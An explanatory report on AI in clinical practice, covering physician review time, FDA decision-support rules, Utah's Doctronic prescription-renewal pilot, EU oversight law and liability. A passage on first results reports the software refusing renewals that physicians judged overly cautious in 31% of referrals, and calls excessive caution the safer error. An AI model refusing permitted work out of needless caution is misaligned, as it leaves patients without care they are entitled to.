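Suppose a nephrologist handles 1,000 routine blood results a month and spends two minutes reading each one and writing an instruction, for a total of 2,000 minutes. Software now drafts all the instructions. It also recommends 40 follow-ups that she would not have ordered, such as repeat tests and phone calls, and each takes ten minutes.

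net minutes saved = 2,000 − (results checked × minutes per check) − 400

| What she checks | Minutes per check | Total checking time | Net minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random sample of 50 | 2 | 100 | 1,500 |
| The 200 results the software finds unusual | 2 | 400 | 1,200 |
| All 1,000, at a glance | 0.5 | 500 | 1,100 |
| All 1,000, fairly carefully | 1.6 | 1,600 | 0 |
| All 1,000, as carefully as before | 2 | 2,000 | −400 |

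The additional follow-up amounts to 0.4 minutes per result. If she has to approve every result, she saves time only when each check takes less than 1.6 minutes. Checks as careful as her original review would add nearly seven hours a month to her workload.

A physician who must approve every result saves time only if she can check an answer much faster than she could produce it. Checking quickly is harder with an LLM's diagnosis than with a marked spot on a scan, so a physician who saves a lot of time approving LLM diagnoses is probably not checking them carefully. A hospital may therefore not get both the time saving and the protection of a physician's review.

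She saves slightly more time by checking only the 200 unusual results than by glancing at all 1,000, and she can give each of the 200 her full attention. Like the sorting that Jia and colleagues recommend, this works only if the software correctly flags the answers that need checking, because she would not see any mistakes among the other 800.

The result also depends on whose time the clinic counts. If a nurse handles the 40 follow-ups, the nephrologist saves another 400 minutes but the clinic saves nothing more. Some follow-up is also worthwhile. In MASAI, the AI group had 83 more recalls but only seven more false alarms, so nearly all the additional recalls were of women who had cancer.

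Assuming a radiologist reads 50 mammograms an hour, the 48,444 fewer readings in MASAI saved roughly 970 hours. Even if each additional recall took an hour of a radiologist's time, the net saving would be nearly 890 hours. The saving was this large because no radiologist had to approve the software's decision to skip a second reading. To approve it properly, a second radiologist would have had to look at the scan, which would have been the second reading.

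## Who may decide and who is liable under the law

Software can save specialists' time by acting without their approval, but only where the law allows it. In the United States, the FDA regulates medical devices, which include much medical software, and the states decide who may practise medicine. A company that wants its software to treat patients unsupervised may need permission from both.

### When decision support isn't a device

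Congress excluded some decision support software from device regulation in a law of December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act. The law firm Covington sets out the four conditions that the software must meet:

1. The developer doesn't intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or signals from laboratory tests or monitoring equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
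3. It supports a health care professional, or gives her recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables her to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

The fourth condition is central to why Congress could leave such software unregulated. If a professional can see why the software recommends something, she can catch its mistakes before they affect the patient, and the FDA has less need to test the software first.

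Suppose a nephrologist prescribes the antibiotic clarithromycin for a kidney transplant patient who takes the anti-rejection drug tacrolimus. The software warns that clarithromycin slows the breakdown of tacrolimus, which can then build up and injure the kidney, and links to the prescribing information. She can check the claim in a minute and choose another antibiotic. If the software displayed only "do not prescribe", she would have to decide whether to follow the warning without being shown the reason for it.

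The condition depends on what the developer intends, so a physician's carelessness doesn't turn the software into a device. If a nephrologist accepts every warning without opening the link, her patients get little protection, but the software still meets the condition. Toro-Tobon and colleagues call this kind of reliance on clinicians fragile.

| Software | Conditions it fails | Likely legal status |
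|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction warning that shows its source | None | Not a device |
| Program that marks suspicious spots on a scan | The first | Device |
| Program that cancels a drug without asking anyone | The third and fourth | Device |

The scan reader is a device even if it only advises a radiologist who makes every decision. The legal boundary therefore doesn't match the boundary between advice and autonomy, since software at A1, the advisory level, may or may not be a device.

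Being a device doesn't make software illegal. It means that the FDA can require evidence and authorisation, as it did for autonomous retinal screening.

### What changed in January 2026

The FDA explains how it applies these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which replaced its 2022 guidance. FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented the new version as a way to cut unnecessary regulation. The law firm Covington sees useful clarifications but no fundamental change, and the details support that view.

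The main change is that the FDA now says it will exercise enforcement discretion for software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, software may recommend a specific approved drug based on a patient's symptoms and history. In 2022, the FDA took the word "recommendations" in the third condition to mean a list of options. For a pregnant woman taking lisinopril, a blood pressure drug that can harm the fetus, a developer might then have had to list options besides stopping the drug, even though no physician should choose them.

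Enforcement discretion means the FDA chooses not to enforce a requirement. The agency hasn't changed its reading of the law, so it could reverse this policy without asking Congress. It also hasn't explained how a developer should decide that only one option is appropriate. A physician can accept a single answer more easily than she can choose from a list, so her ability to check the basis for that answer matters even more.

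The FDA made a similar allowance for some radiology software. A program may turn a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation, provided that a clinician is involved, but it may not analyse the scan itself.

The FDA treats software for urgent decisions much as it did before. It used to exclude such software under the third condition and now does so under the fourth, reasoning that a clinician in a hurry may be unable to review the basis of a recommendation. A program that advises immediate treatment for dangerously high potassium would probably be a device, while one that suggests next month's iron dose might not be. The FDA still doesn't define "time-critical", so cases in between are uncertain.

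The guidance doesn't address AI directly. A physician can check a drug interaction against a reference book, but an LLM's explanation of its advice may not reflect how it produced that advice. The FDA wants recommendations to rest on "well-understood and accepted sources", such as clinical guidelines, but doesn't explain how a developer could show this for an LLM. Covington lists AI-generated prescription renewals among the products whose status remains unclear. Utah was already testing one when the guidance came out.

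### Utah's waiver for Doctronic

Only licensed prescribers can renew a prescription in the United States, and pharmacists generally don't qualify, as Mello explains in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*. A company whose software renews prescriptions by itself would ordinarily break state law.

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend such laws so that companies can test AI under supervision, an arrangement known as a regulatory sandbox. Doctronic, a company that offers an AI health chatbot and video visits with physicians, applied to use AI for renewals. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025.

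The agreement lets Doctronic's software authorise renewals for Utah residents. It lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more. The state licensing division promises not to penalise Doctronic for unlicensed practice or for departing from certain telehealth rules, as long as the company keeps to the agreement. The waiver doesn't cover Doctronic's other activities, and either the office or the company can end it at any time.

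Each renewal still carries a clinician's name. The division agrees not to discipline that clinician for relying on the software, but only if she serves solely as the named prescriber and doesn't deal directly with the patient. A physician who telephoned the patient would be practising medicine in the usual way, so the ordinary rules would apply and she would have less protection from discipline than one who had no contact with the patient.

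### How a renewal works

Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the service began in December 2025, and the state announced it on 6 January. Doctronic charged $4 per renewal. The agreement describes these steps:

1. The patient opens an account and proves her identity. Doctronic tells her that she is dealing with AI, how it will use her data and where she can complain.
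2. She photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches hers.
3. The software looks up her prescriptions in Surescripts, a national database. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a physician.
4. It asks why she takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and monitoring tests.
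5. It applies clinical guidelines and either approves a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or refers her to a physician.
6. An approved renewal goes to her pharmacy, marked as coming from AI. The pharmacist can refer it back to a physician.

The software can't start a drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances such as opioids. Patients can ask for a physician at any point.

The original list of about 190 drugs is broader than the word "routine" suggests. It includes ibuprofen, lisinopril and the diuretic furosemide, which together can cause acute kidney injury. A physician would want a recent creatinine result before renewing all three. The software asks whether the patient has had the appropriate tests, but the agreement lists no step for retrieving the results from the patient's clinic. A woman who had a blood test but never heard that her creatinine had risen could answer every question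 honestly and still get her renewal.

In its *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May 2026, the state office examined whether the pilot should require access to patients' existing health records. It compared the advantages of access with the information US clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. The comparison is sensible because a busy physician may also renew a drug without opening the laboratory results, although she can open them if something worries her.

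### From approval to spot checks

The agreement plans to reduce physicians' involvement in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Physicians' review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | A sample of 5–10% each month |

The software works at A2 in phase one and at A3 from phase two. Accounts of the phases differ. Becker's reports that physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drugs, which would take much longer than reviewing 250 patients overall. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company plans to sample 10% of cases in phase two, a much lighter check than the agreement requires.

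Reviewing 250 patients can reveal common mistakes but may miss rare ones. If the software made a dangerous mistake for 1 patient in 200, there would be about a 29% chance that the first 250 patients included none. The spot checks in phase three are also weak protection against rare errors. If 10 of the 10,000 renewals the software handled in a month were dangerous, a 5% sample would miss all 10 about 60% of the time. Even if the sample included one, that patient might already have taken the drug for weeks.

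### The licensing board's objection

Members of Utah's medical licensing board, which advises the state on physicians' licences, learned of the pilot only after it had started. Eleven of the 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. KSL, which carried an Associated Press report, dates the letter to March, but the copy from the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) is dated 20 April.

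The members argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, because someone has to check for side effects, new drug interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that check, a patient might stay on an outdated treatment for years. Their chair, Alan Smith, later gave the Associated Press the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. The members also objected that the state had approved the pilot without consulting them.

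State officials refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). They pointed out that a physician was approving every renewal, that medical professionals had reviewed the plan beforehand, and that they could cancel the pilot if it proved unsafe. They also complained that the members had sidestepped the purpose of the state's open meetings law by acting outside a public meeting.

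The officials' main point is a good reason not to suspend phase one, but it doesn't apply to phases two and three, which would remove the protection they relied on. The board members' argument also has a weakness, because they described what a careful physician does at each refill, while Doctronic claimed in its proposal to the state that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If that is common in Utah, the software's questions might be an improvement. Neither side presented evidence on how physicians in the state handle refills.

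Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a pro-AI think tank, attributes opposition to medical AI mainly to clinicians' economic fears. Even if he is right, their motives don't change the medical risks, such as the danger of giving a blood thinner to a patient with an ulcer.

The dispute led the state and the board to set up a joint working group, and the state removed some drugs from the list. The Associated Press reported that several were removed, including one for irregular heartbeats, while HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports two. Nolla Health, which in October began testing AI that prescribes acne creams, met with the board before getting approval. A physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

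### The first results

Before the pilot, Doctronic's main evidence was its own scientists' study of 500 urgent-care consultations. The software's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. These figures have little bearing on renewals, where the patient already has a diagnosis and the software must detect that something has changed. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that the state should have demanded data on refills before the launch.

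Fierce Healthcare describes the results from the first five months, which the state published in May 2026. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When she didn't, she asked for more information and a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two physicians supported the renewal in 97% of cases.

Out of 1,000 requests, the software would recommend renewing 720. The first physician would approve about 655 of these and question 65, and the second would agree with the software's recommendation on about 43 of those 65. In the remaining 22, neither physician thought the software had gathered enough information to justify the renewal. In phases two and three, those 22 patients would get their drugs before any physician saw the case.

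The 97% agreement rate is weaker evidence than it looks. Second physicians reviewed only the cases the first had questioned, so their opinions could raise the rate but never lower it. A fairer test would also send the second physicians a sample of the approved renewals without revealing the first physician's answer. The reviewers worked for Doctronic and were checking recommendations the software had already made, which creates a risk of automation bias. The state has begun an independent review.

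When the software did not renew a prescription and referred the patient for clinical reasons, physicians agreed in 69% of cases and considered the decision overly cautious in the other 31%. Excessive caution is the safer error, although a patient who can't renew a blood pressure drug may stop taking it. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company can adjust the software to approve more renewals. If it does, the agreement rates from the first five months will no longer apply to the software in use.

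About three months after the launch, the office reported on the pilot's status on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its software and physicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot benefits patients.

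In July, the Associated Press reported that the company expected to move soon to fully automated refills. In October, the Hungarian news site Origo reported in *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) that a physician still had to approve every renewal. The agreement's first 12 months ended later that month. HealthDay wrote on 4 November that the state had kept the programme, but didn't mention an extension or a new phase. As of December 2026, all the published results therefore come from software working at A2, and they can't show how safe it would be at A3.

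The acne pilot has stricter rules for advancing. Holland & Knight reports that Nolla's software must reach at least 95% agreement with physicians and must never miss a patient who shouldn't receive the drug. Doctronic's agreement lists agreement with physicians as a benchmark but sets no minimum, even though some drugs on its list are far more dangerous than an acne cream. Its 91% agreement rate would fall short of Nolla's standard if the state measured both the same way.

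### The unresolved FDA question

Utah can waive only its own laws. Doctronic's executives consider their software part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. If the software is a medical device, the company may also need FDA authorisation. The executives wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had sought it.

The exclusion for decision support seems unlikely to cover the later phases. From phase two on, no professional receives a recommendation before the renewal goes out, so the software would fail the third and fourth conditions. Phase one is less clear, because a physician reviews each recommendation but the patient uses the chatbot. Even if the software fails the conditions, it is a device only if it also meets the general legal definition of one.

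The FDA hasn't resolved the question. Becker's reported that in January the agency declined to comment to Politico and said the issue was outside its purview. By July, a spokesperson said only that the FDA had not authorised any AI chatbots. Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, thought the agency might defer to the states, as it has on medical marijuana, or step in later. Zach Boyd, director of Utah's AI office, spoke of "devices — maybe you could call them devices — that are purporting to practice medicine".

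The uncertainty matters most if Doctronic expands. Its founders have talked to officials in several other states, and if the FDA later decides that the software needs authorisation, that could stop it in all of them at once. Federal law also sets its own requirements for prescriptions, which no state can waive.

### Human oversight in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI that it classes as high-risk. Medical software is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. Software that helps to diagnose disease or choose treatment usually meets both conditions.

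Under Article 14 of the Act, developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. They must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Hospitals must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

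The Act requires oversight that suits the system's risks, autonomy and setting, but it doesn't require a physician to approve each output. A dialysis machine that used a trained model to adjust fluid removal could comply if a nurse understood it and could override or stop it. Under the same article, two people must normally confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, before anyone acts on it, but the legislators set no such rule for medicine.

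Oversight under the Act is therefore closer to general supervision than to having a physician in the loop. It is less strict than Britain's rule that a human must sign off each X-ray report.

The oversight duty doesn't yet apply to medical devices. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, including medical devices. Manufacturers must still comply with EU device law in the meantime.

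### State laws on who may treat patients

American states other than Utah have mostly left their licensing laws in place, and some have added restrictions on AI. A 2025 Illinois law bars AI in mental health care from making independent therapeutic decisions or talking to clients as a therapist. A licensed professional must review and approve any treatment plan that AI generates, so the law in effect requires case approval, but only in mental health care.

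Ordinary licensing law can also apply to software. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) describes a complaint that Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine filed in May 2026 as the first enforcement action of its kind by a state medical board. States such as Texas and Wyoming have programmes that can waive rules, as Utah's does. Legislators in Iowa and Idaho have proposed licensing AI medical services, which would create a permanent category for what Utah has allowed only as an experiment.

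### Who is liable when a patient is harmed

Permission to use software doesn't determine who pays if the software harms someone. Courts have decided few cases about medical AI, so lawyers mostly reason from older rules.

In the United States, a physician is liable for negligence if she gave worse care than a reasonably competent physician in her specialty would have, and this harmed the patient. A hospital is generally liable for its employees' negligence. It can also be liable for its own negligence, for example if it ignored reports that a program was failing. A manufacturer can be liable if a defective design or an inadequate warning made its product unsafe. These rules are well established, although the details differ between states.

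| What the physician did | Physician | Hospital | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | Liable if a competent colleague would have noticed the error | Liable if it employs her or was careless with the software | Liable if a defect or missing warning caused the harm |
| Rejected right advice | Liable if a competent colleague would have followed it | Liable if it employs her and she was negligent | Usually not liable, because the advice was right |
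| Was absent | Less likely to be liable for a case she never saw | Liable if it chose or monitored the software carelessly | The likeliest target, but the legal standard is unsettled |

More than one party can be liable for the same injury. For example, software might recommend a full dose of gentamicin for a man who has lost both legs, because his low creatinine makes his kidneys look healthier than they are. If his nephrologist prescribes that dose and his kidneys fail, she can't defend herself merely by pointing to the software. A competent nephrologist who had seen him would have known that his creatinine was misleading. The developer may share liability if it never warned users about patients with little muscle, and the hospital would be liable for her negligence if it employs her.

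Rejecting correct advice isn't negligent in itself. An endocrinologist who overrides a "highly suspicious" flag on a thyroid nodule could be wrong and still have acted reasonably, given what she saw on the ultrasound. The patient must also prove that the delay in diagnosis caused harm, which is difficult with a slow-growing cancer. The endocrinologist may therefore fear a lawsuit more than her risk of losing warrants.

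Suing the developer can be difficult in the United States. Courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product, which affects whether a patient can use product liability law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court blocked most state-law claims over devices that have passed premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. Most AI devices reach the market by easier routes, which give their makers less protection from such claims.

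The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A patient must still show a defect, harm and a link between them, but courts can presume some of this if the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

### What scholars expect courts to do

In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued that courts would compare a physician's decision with standard care, whatever the AI advised. Physicians would then be safest using AI to confirm standard treatment and rejecting unusual advice, even though unusual advice is where good software might help most. They expected this to change if using AI became standard care, because a physician who ignored it might then be negligent.

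An experiment partly supports this prediction. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to judge a physician whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged her less harshly if she accepted the recommendation than if she rejected it. Rejecting an unusual recommendation gave her no similar protection. The participants read short scenarios and heard no lawyers or expert witnesses, so the results are weak evidence of what a real jury would decide.

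The AMA's proposed protection for physicians who decline AI advice would reduce this uncertainty for them, but it remains a request to legislators.

The law is least settled where no physician takes part. If Doctronic reached phase three and its software renewed a blood thinner for a man who had developed a stomach ulcer, and he bled severely, the state's waiver wouldn't prevent him from suing. The agreement preserves the legal remedies of anyone harmed by the software. Holland & Knight notes that Utah's newer agreements also don't shield companies from liability. Utah has also confirmed in legislation that companies remain liable for consumer protection violations involving AI, according to the AI office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

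A court would still have to choose a standard. It could ask whether a competent physician would have renewed the drug, as in a malpractice case, or whether a safer design was feasible, as in a product case. If the man answered every question truthfully but nobody asked about black stools, a common sign of bleeding, he might win under either standard. If he had no symptoms and only a blood test in his clinic's records showed the bleeding, the outcome could depend on whether the court expected the software to obtain those records.

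Doctronic has malpractice insurance that, according to Becker's, holds the AI to the same standard of accountability as a physician. The policy doesn't bind a court, but it makes an injured patient more likely to be paid. Doctronic charges $4 a renewal, so a $1 million award would equal its revenue from 250,000 renewals.
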